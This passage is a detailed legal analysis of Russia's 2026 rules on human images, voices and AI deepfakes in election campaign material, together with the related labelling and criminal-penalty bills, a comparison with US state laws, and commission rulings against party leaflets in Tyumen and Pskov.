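The May 2026 law covers every human image and voice in campaign material, and mentions computer-made ones only to make clear that they are included. A party therefore needs a supporter's written consent to use an ordinary photograph of her, just as it does to use a clone of her voice. News reports presented the law more narrowly, as a rule about AI. Business Magazine reported that campaigns now need a citizen's written consent to use an image or voice "created through AI", and www1.ru described a ban on images and voices generated by neural networks.

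That wording comes from the bill before the Legislative Assembly of Irkutsk Oblast. The bill is a good but imperfect guide to the federal text. It inserts nearly identical paragraphs into two statutes, one on elections to the regional assembly and one on municipal elections, as one would expect if the drafters were copying a federal model. The deputies also scheduled the second and final reading for the same sitting, with no stage for amendments, so they seem to have regarded the changes as a formality. The federal article may still differ in its details, and State Duma elections have their own statute.

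### Whose face and voice may appear

The Irkutsk bill begins with a closed list. Campaign material may contain a person's image or voice only in these cases:

1. A party uses the image or voice of a candidate it has nominated, including one on its party list.
2. A candidate uses his or her own image or voice.
3. The person is some other Russian citizen aged 18 or over, has consented in writing, and is not subject to certain legal restrictions.

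The law keeps the permissions that the old paragraph 9.1 gave parties and candidates and extends them to voices. A candidate may still appear among unnamed people. Business Magazine described this as a right to use digital likenesses in materials for "a broad audience without a specific target group", which looks like a mistranslation. The Russian phrase refers to the people around the candidate in the picture, not its audience.

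The old paragraph did not restrict who could read out a radio advertisement. The new list adds voices, so a party needs the announcer's written consent unless he is a candidate. The change also affects authentic recordings of opponents. The old ban on images already kept video of a rival out of a party's advertisements, and now the party cannot use audio of him either, even if it records a promise he really made.

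The consent exception, the main relaxation, does not cover several groups, which the bill identifies only by paragraph numbers in the framework election law. One paragraph bars foreigners, stateless people and foreign organisations from election activity. The others apply to citizens who are in prison or whom a court has declared legally incapable, citizens who also hold a foreign passport or residence permit, people with certain criminal convictions, and people involved in organisations that courts have banned as extremist or terrorist.

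Most of these restrictions exist to decide who may stand for office, and they fit awkwardly in a rule about leaflets. A party cannot print a photograph of a Russian with a second passport, even though she can vote and can urge her neighbours to vote for that party. Maxim Kryukov's *Выборы в Госдуму — 2026* (2026), a guide to the rules in the parliament's newspaper, *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, does not include her among the people barred from campaigning.

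Kryukov also lists many people and bodies that may not campaign, including civil servants, holders of state office, members of election commissions, and journalists while working, but the restrictions in the consent exception do not cover these occupations. On the wording alone, a governor who is not a candidate could sign a form and let a party use his portrait. The separate ban on quoting people who have no right to campaign might stop the party from printing his opinion of it. A commission could decide either way on whether posing for the portrait already amounts to campaigning.

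### The ban on everyone else

The next paragraph of the Irkutsk bill forbids every use outside the list. It applies to the image or voice of a human being, "including an invented or dead one", and to images and recordings made with information technology. The old paragraph 9.1 used the legal term "natural person", which two courts had disagreed about in the Chelyabinsk leaflet case. The new ban drops that term and explicitly covers invented people, so a party can no longer argue that a generated face is lawful because it belongs to nobody.

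According to www1.ru, the ban covers real, fictional and deceased people when a campaign uses them "without their written consent". The consent exception requires the agreement of the person shown, so it cannot apply to fictional or dead people, although this wording suggests it could, and relatives cannot consent on behalf of a dead politician.

The ban on invented voices could cause parties more trouble than the ban on invented faces. Many cheap online videos use a computer voice to read out the text. If that voice belongs to an "invented human being", a party cannot use it in campaign material, because there is nobody to consent. A commission might accept that a plain computer voice is only a tool. But the bill expressly mentions audio made with information technology, and after the Chelyabinsk appeal a cautious party would hire an announcer and file the announcer's consent form.

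Drawings and costumes raise similar doubts. The bill adds a second Russian word for image, *obraz*, which can also mean a figure or a character. The drafters may have wanted to cover cartoons, sculptures and avatars that might not otherwise count as pictures of a person. Read literally, though, the word also covers a fictional pensioner played by an actor in a party's video, and a fictional character cannot give consent. Commissions would probably accept the actor's consent to the use of his own face, since otherwise no party could film a sketch, but an actor made up to look like Stalin would be a harder case.

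Any party may still use AI-generated animals, buildings and machines. An advertisement could show the giant animals from the Chuvash governor's videos on their own, but a party would have to file a form to give them a human voice.

### The consent form and the foreign-agent notice

A party or candidate using the consent exception must document, on a form approved by the CEC, that the person agreed and is not subject to any of the legal restrictions. The Irkutsk bill requires the campaign to submit this document with the copy of the material that already goes to the election commission before distribution. For television and radio, the campaign submits it with the copy of the advertisement and the information about whose image appears in it, which must now also cover voices.

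A signed agreement in the party's own files is therefore not enough. The bill adds the filing duty to the general rules on printed and audiovisual campaign material, so a leaflet without the form is probably unlawful even if the person pictured agreed to appear.

This paperwork is in addition to the older rule requiring consent for quotations, which Kryukov lists among those still in force. A leaflet with a teacher's portrait and her endorsement therefore needs her consent to use both her face and her words. One document might cover both, depending on how the CEC designed the form.

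The form also matters because consent could cover a single leaflet or a whole campaign, and could cover a photograph without covering an AI model trained on it. Somebody also has to check that the person has no foreign residence permit and no disqualifying conviction. If the form relies on the person's own declaration, the party can hardly verify it. Liability under Article 5.12 requires fault, so a party that believed a false declaration would have a reasonable defence against a fine, but it might still have to withdraw the leaflet.

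People affiliated with a foreign agent may appear in campaign material, but only with a notice disclosing the affiliation. Russian election law has used this category since 2021, when it applied to candidates. Interfax's *Putin signs legislation regulating individual foreign agents running in elections* (2021) gives as examples a candidate who has helped manage a foreign media outlet designated as a foreign agent, and one who has founded or worked for such an outlet. The Irkutsk bill extends the notice to any affiliated individual who appears in campaign material. A designated outlet's former accountant would seem to need the notice to appear in a local candidate's campaign material.

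The paragraph does not set the notice's size or wording. It also provides no notice for foreign agents themselves, probably because they cannot appear at all. Their number keeps growing. In *Russia's State Duma tightens rules for foreign agents* (2026), the independent Russian outlet Meduza counted more than 1,200 people and organisations on the register. For people who are only affiliated with foreign agents, the notice may have much the same effect as a ban, because no party wants the words "foreign agent" on its leaflet and it can easily find another supporter to photograph.

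### Penalties and enforcement

The Irkutsk bill contains no fines, because the penalties are in the federal Code of Administrative Offences. Article 5.12 of the code already covered breaches of the old image ban and presumably covers breaches of the new one in the same way. Neither the bill nor the reports on the law's adoption mention a special penalty for using AI, so a party that uses a banned AI-generated image commits the same kind of offence as one that uses a banned photograph.

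Enforcement follows the existing procedure too. Election commissions check the material, the police and other authorities can open a case, and a justice of the peace usually hears it. Since 2021 election commissions have also been able to ask the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, to restrict access to unlawful campaign material online. This matters for deepfakes because the regulator can act against a web page without knowing who made the video, though it cannot so easily act against copies that people forward in private chats.

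The commission's objection probably deters a registered party more than the fine does. A party that has printed thousands of newspapers in August does not have time to win a lawsuit over one picture before the September vote, so it will usually reprint them. The commission can therefore enforce its reading of the law without a court confirming it, which makes doubtful cases matter more than they would in a slower procedure.

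### Five cases

A candidate may use an AI avatar of himself in a video to greet voters and explain his programme. The exceptions to the ban on computer-made likenesses include a candidate's use of his own image and voice. He needs no consent form, since the form applies only to people other than the candidates, and the Irkutsk bill does not require him to tell voters that they are watching an avatar.

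The image rules allow a candidate's avatar to look 15 years younger than he is, or to speak fluent Tatar when he knows only Russian. The separate ban on deception in Article 56 might still apply if the video gives false information and passes for authentic, but a court would have to decide whether a flattering copy of a real candidate misleads voters in the sense of that article. A party may also use the image and voice of its own candidates. As the list is worded, it could even generate a speech that one of them never gave, although the candidate would presumably object.

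An AI-made crowd of invented people is unlawful if it appears alone. The Chelyabinsk leaflet would therefore be unlawful today, even with a label, and there would be no need to argue about natural persons. The law is less clear if the party places the crowd behind its candidate. The list allows images of a candidate among an indefinite group of people, and the ban on invented people has an exception for everything on the list. A party could therefore argue that it may show a candidate in a crowd, whether the crowd is photographed or computer-generated. The commission could reply that "people" in the list means real people, so the exception covers only the candidate and any real bystanders. The party's argument seems slightly better on the wording, but its result is more worrying, because making an empty square look packed is one of the few uses of invented people that could mislead voters.

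The law forbids portraits of dead politicians in campaign materials, whether they are photographs, oil paintings or AI-generated images. An election commission in the Tyumen region applied the ban even to a newspaper's photograph of a Lenin monument, according to Meduza's *Russian region bars Communist Party from using Lenin in campaign materials* (2026). Meduza dates the ban on images of the dead to May 2026, but the Supreme Court had already listed them among forbidden images in its 2024 ruling. A party may still print a dead politician's name and describe what he did, because the provision covers only images and voices.

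Suppose a well-known singer signs a form allowing a party to clone her voice, and the party uses the clone in a radio advertisement. The image and voice rules permit the advertisement if she is an adult Russian citizen with no disqualifying restriction and the party files the form in time. The advertisement would be unlawful if the singer were 17, a foreigner, dead, or the holder of a Latvian residence permit, even if she or her heirs had consented.

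It is unclear how much the singer has agreed to. If the clone praises the party, the older rule on quotations probably requires her consent to the words as well. That would protect her from a party that obtained general permission and then wrote whatever it liked. The consent rule benefits listeners only indirectly, because they would not learn from it that she never recorded the words. A judge might find the clone harmless, since she endorsed the message, or might see it as a fake recording that passes for authentic.

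An anonymous fake video of a rival breaks almost all of these rules. The rival is not the maker's own candidate and has not consented. The video is deceptive, so it also violates Article 56 if it counts as campaign material. It probably does, because Kryukov's list of forms of campaigning includes calls to vote against a candidate and any activity that helps to create a negative attitude towards one. Nobody has named the maker on the video, paid for it from an election fund or sent the commission a copy.

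All of this was true before May 2026. The new law adds a ban on the rival's cloned voice, which is useful if the fake is only an audio recording and a court doubts that it deceives anyone. The law does not help the police find the maker of the fake. If they fail, nobody can be fined, and the commission can only ask Roskomnadzor to restrict access to the pages it knows about.

### A test of likeness

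In these cases, the outcome depends on whose face or voice the material contains and whether the right form is on file, and hardly at all on whether voters are likely to believe something false. The image rules allow the avatar that speaks Tatar and the cloned singer, which could both mislead people, but forbid the openly artificial steelworker and the photographed monument, which mislead nobody. The anonymous fake is the only deceptive example that is forbidden, and it was already forbidden because it is deceptive.

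There is a serious case for such a test. Deception is hard to prove, especially in the few weeks of a campaign, because somebody has to show that the content is false and that voters could take it for real, and may need an expert to establish that AI made it. Under the new rules, a commission can compare the faces in a leaflet with the list of candidates and the consent forms. It doesn't have to guess at anyone's intentions or judge whether a political claim is true, and many people would not want a Russian election commission to make that judgment.

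The test also remains workable as image generators improve. Under the law's actual wording, a party that wants to keep a stranger's picture has to produce a real adult who agreed to it, which answers Ilinyh's worry about lookalikes. A rule limited to AI images, as the press described this one, would become harder to apply.

The law also protects private citizens. Using someone's face on a leaflet without her signed consent is a violation, even if she cannot prove that the picture is false or that it damaged her reputation.

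But the ban also covers a great deal of honest political speech. A party cannot show genuine footage of a minister breaking a promise, a cartoon of the governor, or a picture of the founder of its own movement. Private people can also be liable for unlawful campaign material, and Kryukov says campaigning includes expressing a preference for a party and describing what might happen if a particular candidate wins. A voter who posts a mocking picture of a candidate with an appeal to vote for somebody else would seem to need that candidate's written consent, which few are likely to give.

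The burden probably falls more heavily on the opposition. Criticism of people in power often includes images of them, and they can refuse consent. Officials also appear in the news as part of their work, which may count as informing voters and so escape the campaign rules. The consent form may discourage opposition supporters from appearing on leaflets, because they have to put their names on a document that goes to a state body in a country where some opposition politicians have faced prosecution. None of this shows that legislators wanted such an effect, and the consent exception gave every party, including the KPRF, more freedom to show its supporters than it had before.

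The law also does little to restrain anonymous makers, which is even more damaging because its declared aims include curbing deepfakes. Its defenders can fairly say that Article 56 still bans deception and that the image rules were never meant to be enough on their own, but this leaves only the old ban to deal with the most harmful fakes.

Parliament could have kept most of the ban's advantages by limiting it to realistic images and voices of living people who had not consented, with an exception for authentic recordings. Commissions would still not have to prove intent to deceive, and the steelworker, the monument and the cartoon would all be lawful. But commissions would have to decide what counts as realistic and whether a recording is authentic, and authenticity would get harder to judge as deepfakes improved.

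### How American states draw the line

The United States has no federal law on deepfakes in political advertising, but more than 30 states had passed rules on them by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's overview, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most require a disclaimer. New Mexico and Mississippi, for example, require advertisers to label deepfakes clearly, in a form viewers can see or hear, and Colorado and Washington also require a marker in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. Other states, including Maryland and Texas, ban realistic impersonations intended to deceive voters. In Montana and Virginia, candidates imitated by AI can sue much as trademark or copyright owners can.

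This last group comes closest to the Russian law, because the claim rests on a person's control over their own likeness. But the American claims concern imitations of real people and do not forbid invented people.

*Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (Balderree, 2026), a proposal in Utah that is not law, is an example of a ban aimed at deception. It would prohibit a political deepfake if AI produced it, a reasonable person would believe it to be real, the person shown did not consent, and its purpose is to injure a candidate or influence an election. The ban would apply for 45 days before a nominating convention, primary, general or special election, to anyone who distributes such a deepfake knowingly or with reckless disregard. A violation would be a class B misdemeanor, a minor criminal offence.

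Only the lack of consent has a counterpart in the Russian image rules. The two countries would therefore treat the five cases quite differently. The American columns are approximate because definitions vary by state.

| Case | Russia's May 2026 law | Disclaimer law | Ban on deceptive fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own AI avatar | Lawful without a label | Lawful with a label | Probably lawful; the candidate consented |
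| AI crowd of invented people | Unlawful, except perhaps behind a candidate | May need a label | Probably lawful; it impersonates nobody |
| Portrait of a dead politician | Unlawful | Lawful; an AI version may need a label | Lawful unless it is a realistic fake meant to deceive |
| Celebrity's cloned voice, with consent | Lawful once the campaign files the form | Lawful with a label | Lawful under the Utah proposal; elsewhere intent may matter |
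| Anonymous fake video of a rival | Unlawful | Unlawful without a label | Unlawful; in the Utah proposal, only within 45 days of the vote |

American rules leave much more room for political speech, partly because courts require it. Most state rules allow deepfakes in satire and parody. Courts have overturned laws in California and Hawaii that did not exempt satire, because they violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. A similar exemption in Russia would protect a caricature of the governor, but the Irkutsk bill's paragraphs on images and voices don't include one.

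Balderree's proposal would also be harder to enforce, because a prosecutor would have to establish the maker's purpose and the distributor's state of mind, as well as show that the video was realistic. A Russian commission only has to find that the form is missing. In most US states with such laws, a candidate depicted in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for or sponsored the advertisement. California lets anyone sue, while in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

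Candidates who sue do not have to wait for an official to act, which helps where officials may favour one side. But they need to know whom to sue, and a disclaimer law relies on the advertiser to add the label. A forger who uses a throwaway account is therefore about as hard to reach in Utah as in Irkutsk.

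## June to October 2026: mandatory labelling rejected, criminal penalties proposed

The consent rules of May 2026 cover only campaign material, so they normally don't apply to a fake video of ballot stuffing. In 2025 and 2026, deputies, ministries and investigators proposed measures outside election law that would have covered deepfakes regardless of who made them. Some would have required labels on AI-made content, and others would have raised the penalties for crimes involving it. Only one of these measures is known to have become law, and its labelling rule takes effect in March 2027, more than five months after the State Duma vote.

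### The labelling bill and the fines

In July 2025 Sergei Boyarsky, head of the State Duma's committee on information policy, supported mandatory labelling, arguing that people have a right to know whether a human or AI wrote a text, according to www1.ru's *Created by Non-Humans* (2025). On 14 November the deputies Dmitry Gusev, Alexei Zhuravlyov and Mikhail Delyagin submitted bill No. 1069302-8 to the State Duma. It would have made labels compulsory for AI-made video. A companion bill, No. 1069331-8, set the fines.

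The labelling bill applied to any video that AI had wholly or partly created, altered or processed so that it imitated real objects, people, events or actions. KKMP, a Russian law firm that analysed both bills, stressed that the duty did not extend to text, still images or sound. The advertising trade publication Sostav reported in *State Duma Rejects Bill on Mandatory Labelling of AI Content* (2026) that the bill also covered images and text. KKMP is probably right, because the bill's title mentions only video. If so, neither a cloned voice in an audio message nor an AI-made leaflet would have needed a label.

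Each video had to show the words "Created using artificial intelligence" or "Generated by AI" throughout playback. The file also had to contain a machine-readable tag with information on the use of AI, the date of the tag and an identifier for the site's owner. The tag had to survive copying and downloading and be impossible to remove without special tools.

The duty would have fallen on the owners of websites and platforms. Digital Policy Alert's *Russia*, an entry on a site that tracks digital legislation, lists social networks and video-hosting services among them. The companion bill would have added an Article 13.54 to the Code of Administrative Offences, with fines of 10,000 to 50,000 roubles for private citizens, 100,000 to 200,000 for officials and 200,000 to 500,000 for companies. Because the people who made the videos had no duty to label them, platforms would have had to find the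 AI videos among their users' uploads. KKMP warned that platforms might also have to check videos published before the law.

Gusev described the duty differently when he presented the bill. According to Sostav, he told deputies that someone who posts an AI video on social media without saying so is responsible for it, and that 70% of citizens cannot tell such videos from real ones. If so, most people could not know whether a clip they were sharing needed a label. He added that labels would be easy to check and cost nothing extra, which is hard to reconcile with the detection systems platforms would have needed.

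By April 2026 Boyarsky's committee had turned against the bill. Its first deputy chair, Anton Gorelkin, said the rule would require labels on 90% of the internet, while scammers would label nothing, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026). In the June debate he called the measure hard to implement because the sponsors had not specified at what stage to add the label or who would answer for its accuracy. Gusev's account differs from the bill's text, which suggests that Gorelkin had a point. The State Duma voted the bill down on 10 June.

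The State Duma had already returned the bill on fines to its sponsors on 28 November 2025, two weeks after they submitted it, because it lacked the required government opinion. Digital Policy Alert lists the bill as under deliberation, but its entry records only the bill's introduction, so it probably omits the return. It is unclear whether the sponsors resubmitted the bill. After June they had little reason to, since the fines would have punished breaches of a duty that the State Duma had refused to create.

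### How a duty became an option

The government had meanwhile been preparing its own AI law. The Digital Development Ministry published a draft on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April. According to www1.ru (2026), the draft required AI content on online platforms to be labelled, so for a few months both the ministry and the three deputies were proposing compulsory labels.

The ministry's version was later changed. A revised bill, No. 1271570-8, reached the State Duma on 25 June, 15 days after the deputies' bill was rejected. On 4 July the radio station Business FM reported, in *Labelling of AI Content in Russia to Be Voluntary* (2026), that the final version only required platforms to let users label AI content. The State Duma passed the bill at first reading on 7 July and at second and third reading the next day. Putin signed it, and the official legal portal published it on 26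 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

The law's platform rule covers social networks, media outlets, marketplaces and other services with more than 500,000 daily users, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI*. These services must offer a way to attach a warning to AI-made content, but nobody has to use it. Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026, but the labelling provisions start on 1 March 2027. A lawyer at an advertising agency told Sostav's Darya Dmitrieva for *AI in Law* (2026) that the format of the warning did not yet exist in October.

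Voluntary labelling covers only audio and visual material made with "large foundation models". *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) explains that a model must meet all of the law's criteria to count as one. Among other things, it must have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), perform a wide range of tasks and serve as a basis for other software. ChatGPT and Russia's GigaChat qualify. A small program that only clones voices or swaps faces probably does not, although such programs can make convincing deepfakes. This matters little while labels are voluntary, but it would leave a large gap if parliament later made them compulsory and kept the same definition.

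Gorelkin was the most public opponent of compulsory labels. In March he told the state news agency TASS that neural networks already produced more than half of the content on social platforms and that the share might reach 90%, which would make labels meaningless. He suggested marking human-made work instead, as shops mark farm produce. In April he said 90% of content would need labels, a figure he had given in March as a forecast.

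It is less clear who persuaded the government. Large companies and business associations criticised the ministry's draft, and Meduza reports that the revision accepted some of their objections but does not say whether labelling was one of them. According to the law firm Denuo, a presidential council on civil legislation found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. The drafters then also dropped the provisions on liability for the use of AI. The State Duma's vote of 10 June may have mattered as much as these criticisms, since the government had little reason to propose a requirement that deputies had just rejected.

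### Two attempts to restore the duty

In August a working group of the same presidential council drafted amendments to the new AI law and the Civil Code that would oblige users to label images, audio and video they make with AI. The state would set the label's format, but the draft did not define a penalty for omitting it, according to the technology site CNews in *Russian Users Will Have to Label Material Made by Neural Networks* (2026). The headline overstated the draft's status, as there is no sign that anyone has introduced it in parliament.

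On 17 August four deputies, including Nina Ostanina and Sergei Obukhov of the KPRF, submitted a bill that would require whoever provides access to a large foundation model to label the content it creates. The government would decide the label's format, content and placement. Yelena Badich reported the bill in *Labelling Proposed for Content Created by Foundation Models* (2026), an article in the parliament's newspaper. It is unclear whether the State Duma has considered the bill since.

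The labelling duty is better placed on companies that run image generators than on users or platforms. A user who wants to deceive will leave the label off, and a platform has to guess which videos are fake, but the company knows that AI made the picture and can mark it automatically. Automatic marking fails when people run a freely downloadable model on their own computers or use a foreign service that ignores Russian law, and users can crop out a visible mark. It would still label many casual fakes, because their makers tend to use whatever service is easiest.

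### Criminal penalties

Proposals for tougher punishment date back to at least September 2024. A bill reported in www1.ru's *They Will Fight Back* (2024) would have added deepfakes to several articles of the Criminal Code. It would have allowed penalties of two years in prison or a fine of up to 1.5 million roubles for defamation using a victim's voice or image, and six years in prison for fraud using deepfakes.

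On 14 July 2026 deputies from the nationalist party LDPR, led by Leonid Slutsky, and two senators submitted a broader bill, No. 1288702-8. It would add deepfakes to Article 63 of the Criminal Code, the general list of circumstances that count against a defendant at sentencing. The bill covers AI-made recordings and images that show real people saying or doing things they did not. Unlike the May 2026 election law, it covers invented people only when someone uses them to commit a crime.

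Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko replied that the government's position had not changed since it reviewed similar ideas in July 2024 and August 2025, Badich wrote in *Proposal to Treat Criminals' Use of Deepfakes as an Aggravating Circumstance* (2026). The government argued that other branches of law did not regulate deepfakes, so courts might misapply the term if it appeared in criminal law alone, Natalya Kozlova wrote in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, in *Bill Submitted to the Duma Would Make Deepfakes an Aggravating Circumstance* (2026). By July 2026 the claim about other branches of law was only partly true, because election law already restricted computer-made likenesses, though it did not define a deepfake.

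The Supreme Court's objection was more practical. Few criminal cases had involved AI, so it preferred to add deepfakes to the definitions of particular crimes, such as fraud. An aggravating circumstance under Article 63 affects the judge's choice within the existing range of penalties, while a new element in the definition of fraud can raise the range itself. The court's approach would also let parliament choose the crimes in which a fake face or voice does the most harm. Kozlova thought the LDPR bill might take effect as early as September, but there is no sign that it passed.

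Two weeks later the Investigative Committee, the federal agency that handles serious crimes, announced a still broader draft that would make the use of AI or of information and communication technology an aggravating circumstance for any crime. The committee's head, Alexander Bastrykin, argued that changes to individual articles would soon become outdated, as Life.ru reported in *Investigative Committee Proposes Tougher Punishment for Crimes Using AI* (2026). Courts would apply the rule only when the technology was the main means of achieving the criminal result, so a thief would not get a longer sentence just for carrying a phone. The committee cannot introduce bills itself, and the text was still a draft at the end of July.

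On 12 August the business newspaper Vedomosti reported another bill to increase criminal liability for crimes involving AI and deepfakes (*Bill to Toughen Punishment for Deepfakes Submitted to the State Duma*, 2026). It is unclear how this bill relates to Bastrykin's draft or how it later progressed. In September the Interior Ministry made a narrower proposal to treat AI use as an aggravating circumstance in defamation, unlawful access to information and the creation of malicious software (*Interior Ministry Proposes Making AI Use an Aggravating Circumstance*, on the business site RB.ru, 2026). This is closer to what the Supreme Court wanted, but it too seems to have remained a proposal.

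The Interior Ministry's plan is the most relevant to elections because it mentions defamation. Heavier sentences help only if the deepfake is part of a crime, and breaches of Article 5.12 are administrative offences. A fake video of a candidate confessing to taking bribes could be criminal defamation, but one of anonymous officials stuffing a ballot box defames nobody in particular, so there might be no crime to which the aggravating circumstance could apply.

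The fine for degrading AI images that made headlines in October comes from existing law, not a new bill. The lawyer Sergei Zhorin was explaining that law, according to the news agency Tatar-inform in *Creating Degrading Photos with AI Could Bring a Fine of up to 10,000 Roubles* (2026). Someone who publicly distributes a humiliating AI collage of an acquaintance can be fined up to 10,000 roubles for insult under Article 5.61 of the Code of Administrative Offences. Article 152.1 of the Civil Code also lets people demand the removal of unlawfully distributed pictures of themselves and, in some cases, claim compensation. These rules also apply during elections, and a victim can use them without showing that the image was campaign material.

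### What a label could achieve

Gorelkin was right that scammers would not label their content. But less than two months before it rejected the labelling bill, the State Duma had accepted the same weakness in its election law, because someone who forges a video of a rival will not file a consent form. If evasion by deceivers is enough reason to reject a rule, it counts against both. A labelling rule would have at least a modest use against deceivers, because a missing label can be easier to prove than an intention to mislead, though the authorities would still need to show that AI made the video.

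His argument about volume is stronger for the internet as a whole. The rejected bill covered video that AI had merely "processed", and KKMP could not tell whether this included noise removal or colour correction. If nearly every video carried a warning, viewers would stop noticing the warnings. Ivan Stoletov, who runs an AI advertising studio, made a similar point to Dmitrieva, saying it was pointless to label everything made using a neural network at some stage. Requiring labels only for realistic depictions of people and events would avoid much of this problem.

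The argument hardly applies to election campaigns. Parties already file each leaflet and video with a commission, so adding a line about AI would take almost no extra effort. The party could keep its picture unless the line was missing, in which case the commission could object.

The rejected general labelling bill did not apply to leaflets, and neither it nor the July law made a label a defence under election law. From March 2027 a party will be able to attach an official AI warning to a video of AI-generated steelworkers on a large platform, but the video will still be unlawful campaign material. Only a change to election law could have made the label a defence, and the earlier bill on marked AI images in State Duma campaigns attempted such a change.

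If labelling is voluntary, voters can't infer anything from a missing label, because honest users may leave it off too. Gorelkin's idea of marking human-made work could in principle help with genuine recordings, such as an observer's film of ballot stuffing. But somebody would have to certify the film as authentic, and an observer who accuses officials of fraud could hardly rely on the state to do it.

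## Summer 2026: how commissions applied the law to parties

Election commissions in two regions objected to party images that were not deepfakes. In August 2026 the KPRF's branch in Tyumen, a region in western Siberia, reprinted 20,000 campaign newspapers because they contained a photograph of a Lenin monument. According to the business daily Kommersant's report *Tyumen Election Commission Rejects Campaign Newspapers with Photo of Lenin Monument* (2026), this was probably the first time the ban on images of dead people had worked in practice. Two weeks later the election commission of the Pskov region, in the north-west, ordered the Yabloko party to withdraw a cartoon of people holding placards.

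### The Lenin monument

The photograph illustrated the newspaper's "Good Deeds" section, about a monument put up in the Siberian town of Tobolsk in 2024. According to Alexei Salov's *Communists Forbidden to Take Pride in Their Dead Leader* (2026), an article in the weekly Argumenty Nedeli, KPRF leader Gennady Zyuganov paid for the statue and communist deputies paid for the square around it. The town later received the statue as a gift.

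Nikolai Shadrin, a member of the regional election commission, objected to the photograph. According to Tamara Kazantseva, who leads the party's regional branch, he sent the newspaper to Moscow, and the reply was that the party could not distribute it. The party had cited Article 1276 of the Civil Code, which lets people freely reproduce works of art that stand in public places. It did not sue. Kazantseva said the party knew it would lose, and its central committee advised her not to spend time on litigation.

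The second print run carried a picture of Kazantseva instead of the monument and cost 52,000 roubles, or about $600. The commission had no complaint about it. The party promised to hand out the original newspapers after the election.

The Civil Code was a weak defence because Article 1276 limits the sculptor's right to object to photographs of the statue, while the election commission objected to showing the man it depicts. The party could have argued instead that a photograph of a monument shows a public object and not a person. That would also have been difficult, because the old paragraph 9.1 already covered works of art and the 2026 wording is, if anything, broader.

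The commission said it had never officially received a KPRF newspaper with the monument in it. It added that such a newspaper would have broken the law, because campaign material may not show dead people "in any form", including as a monument or a painting. Salov nevertheless opens his article by saying that the commission had found the print run unlawful. Shadrin probably saw the newspaper before the party filed it, and the full commission may never have voted on it.

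A party can challenge a formal decision in court, as the KPRF did in Chelyabinsk in 2025, but it is much harder to challenge one commission member's advice, even if he has checked it with Moscow. Time was also short. The Chelyabinsk court ruled 19 days after the commission's decision. At that speed, a Tyumen court would have ruled in early September, and its ruling could still have been appealed. Reprinting cost $600, so it was the sensible choice.

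The Tyumen case may have been the first use of the new wording, as Kommersant thought, but the old ban already allowed commissions to reject a portrait of Lenin.

Disputes over pictures in general are much older. In November, Kommersant's *Lawyers Study the "Killer Rule" on Removal from Elections* (2026) covered a study of 327 court decisions over 20 years. Claimants most often challenged the use of photographs and images, which accounted for up to 38.7% of the disputes. Some of these were probably about copyright, so the figure does not show how often anyone enforced the ban on showing people.

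### The cartoon in Pskov

Yabloko's 15-second video showed stylised people standing on green grass with placards for about three seconds. The placards carried the name of the party's Pskov branch and slogans such as "For peace and freedom!" and "For life without fear". The regional commission warned the party about the video in writing, according to the Pskov News Agency's *Yabloko Campaign Video Violates the Law, Election Commission Says* (2026).

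The commission accepted that the figures were minimalist cartoons and did not depict particular citizens or candidates. But it said they could have been made with digital tools or AI, so it applied the ban on images of invented people created with information technology. It found that the exceptions for candidates and consenting citizens did not cover the figures.

It therefore never established that AI had made the cartoon, and it may not have needed to. If the federal text follows the Irkutsk bill, the ban also covers invented figures drawn in pencil. Even if it covered only computer-made people, "digital tools" would include the software used to make almost any modern cartoon.

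The new wording had also ruled out the argument that won the KPRF its first case in Chelyabinsk. Yabloko could only have argued that a figure this simple is a symbol, not an invented person. That seems reasonable for a drawing closer to a road sign than to a portrait. The commission's reasoning sets no limit on how crude a drawing can be and still count as a person.

The commission told the party to immediately stop distributing the video in both the State Duma election and the regional one, and to remove or block it online. If the party continued, the commission could turn to the police, the courts and Roskomnadzor.

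The Supreme Court cancelled Yabloko's registration for the State Duma election and dismissed its appeal on 17 August, according to Regina Minibaeva's 2026 report in *Tyumen Oblast Today* on the allocation of free newspaper space. A court also removed the party from the Pskov regional election at the request of a rival party, Rodina, as Radio Svoboda reported in *Court Removes Yabloko from Elections in Pskov Region*. Yabloko still had candidates in individual constituencies.

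One of them, Yevgeny Vasiliev, had a separate dispute with the same commission. On 12 September it declared a piece of his printed campaign material unlawful and decided to refer it to law enforcement, the Pskov News Agency reported. The commission's announcement did not say which rule Vasiliev had broken, so the dispute may not have involved images.

Other complaints that summer had a different basis, such as the timing of campaign material. Kommersant reported on 23 September that the election commission in Udmurtia, a republic near the Urals, had upheld a complaint about a digital billboard in Izhevsk that showed KPRF campaign material on voting days.

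### The commissions' literal reading

The political analyst Konstantin Kalachev told reporters that the Tyumen decision was formally correct but in substance a mockery. He warned that the same reading could rule out almost any monument to a historical figure, including the Red Square monument to Minin and Pozharsky, who led a volunteer army in the early 17th century, and that parties would lose the right to show the people whose ideas they claim to continue.

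A ban on showing the dead "in any form" could also cover statues. A video might show a candidate laying flowers beside the sculpted soldiers of a war memorial, who are either dead or invented, or a poet's statue in the background of a town square. Most commissions would presumably ignore both, but it is hard to say why the wording would allow them.

The commissions say they are applying the law as written, and they have a strong case based on its wording. Parliament banned images of dead and invented people without an exception for monuments or cartoons. A literal reading also keeps officials from deciding which dead people are acceptable. If a commission allowed Pushkin and refused Stalin, it would be making a political choice, and the KPRF would have a stronger complaint. The CEC's involvement in the Tyumen case could also help keep the rule consistent across regions.

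But courts and commissions have not always read the law so literally. In the Chelyabinsk case, the appeal court used the purpose of the image ban to resolve unclear wording. The same purpose could have justified a narrower reading in Tyumen and Pskov, because neither a photograph of a real monument the party had paid for nor a cartoon crowd gives voters a false idea of anyone.

### Which parties the ban affected

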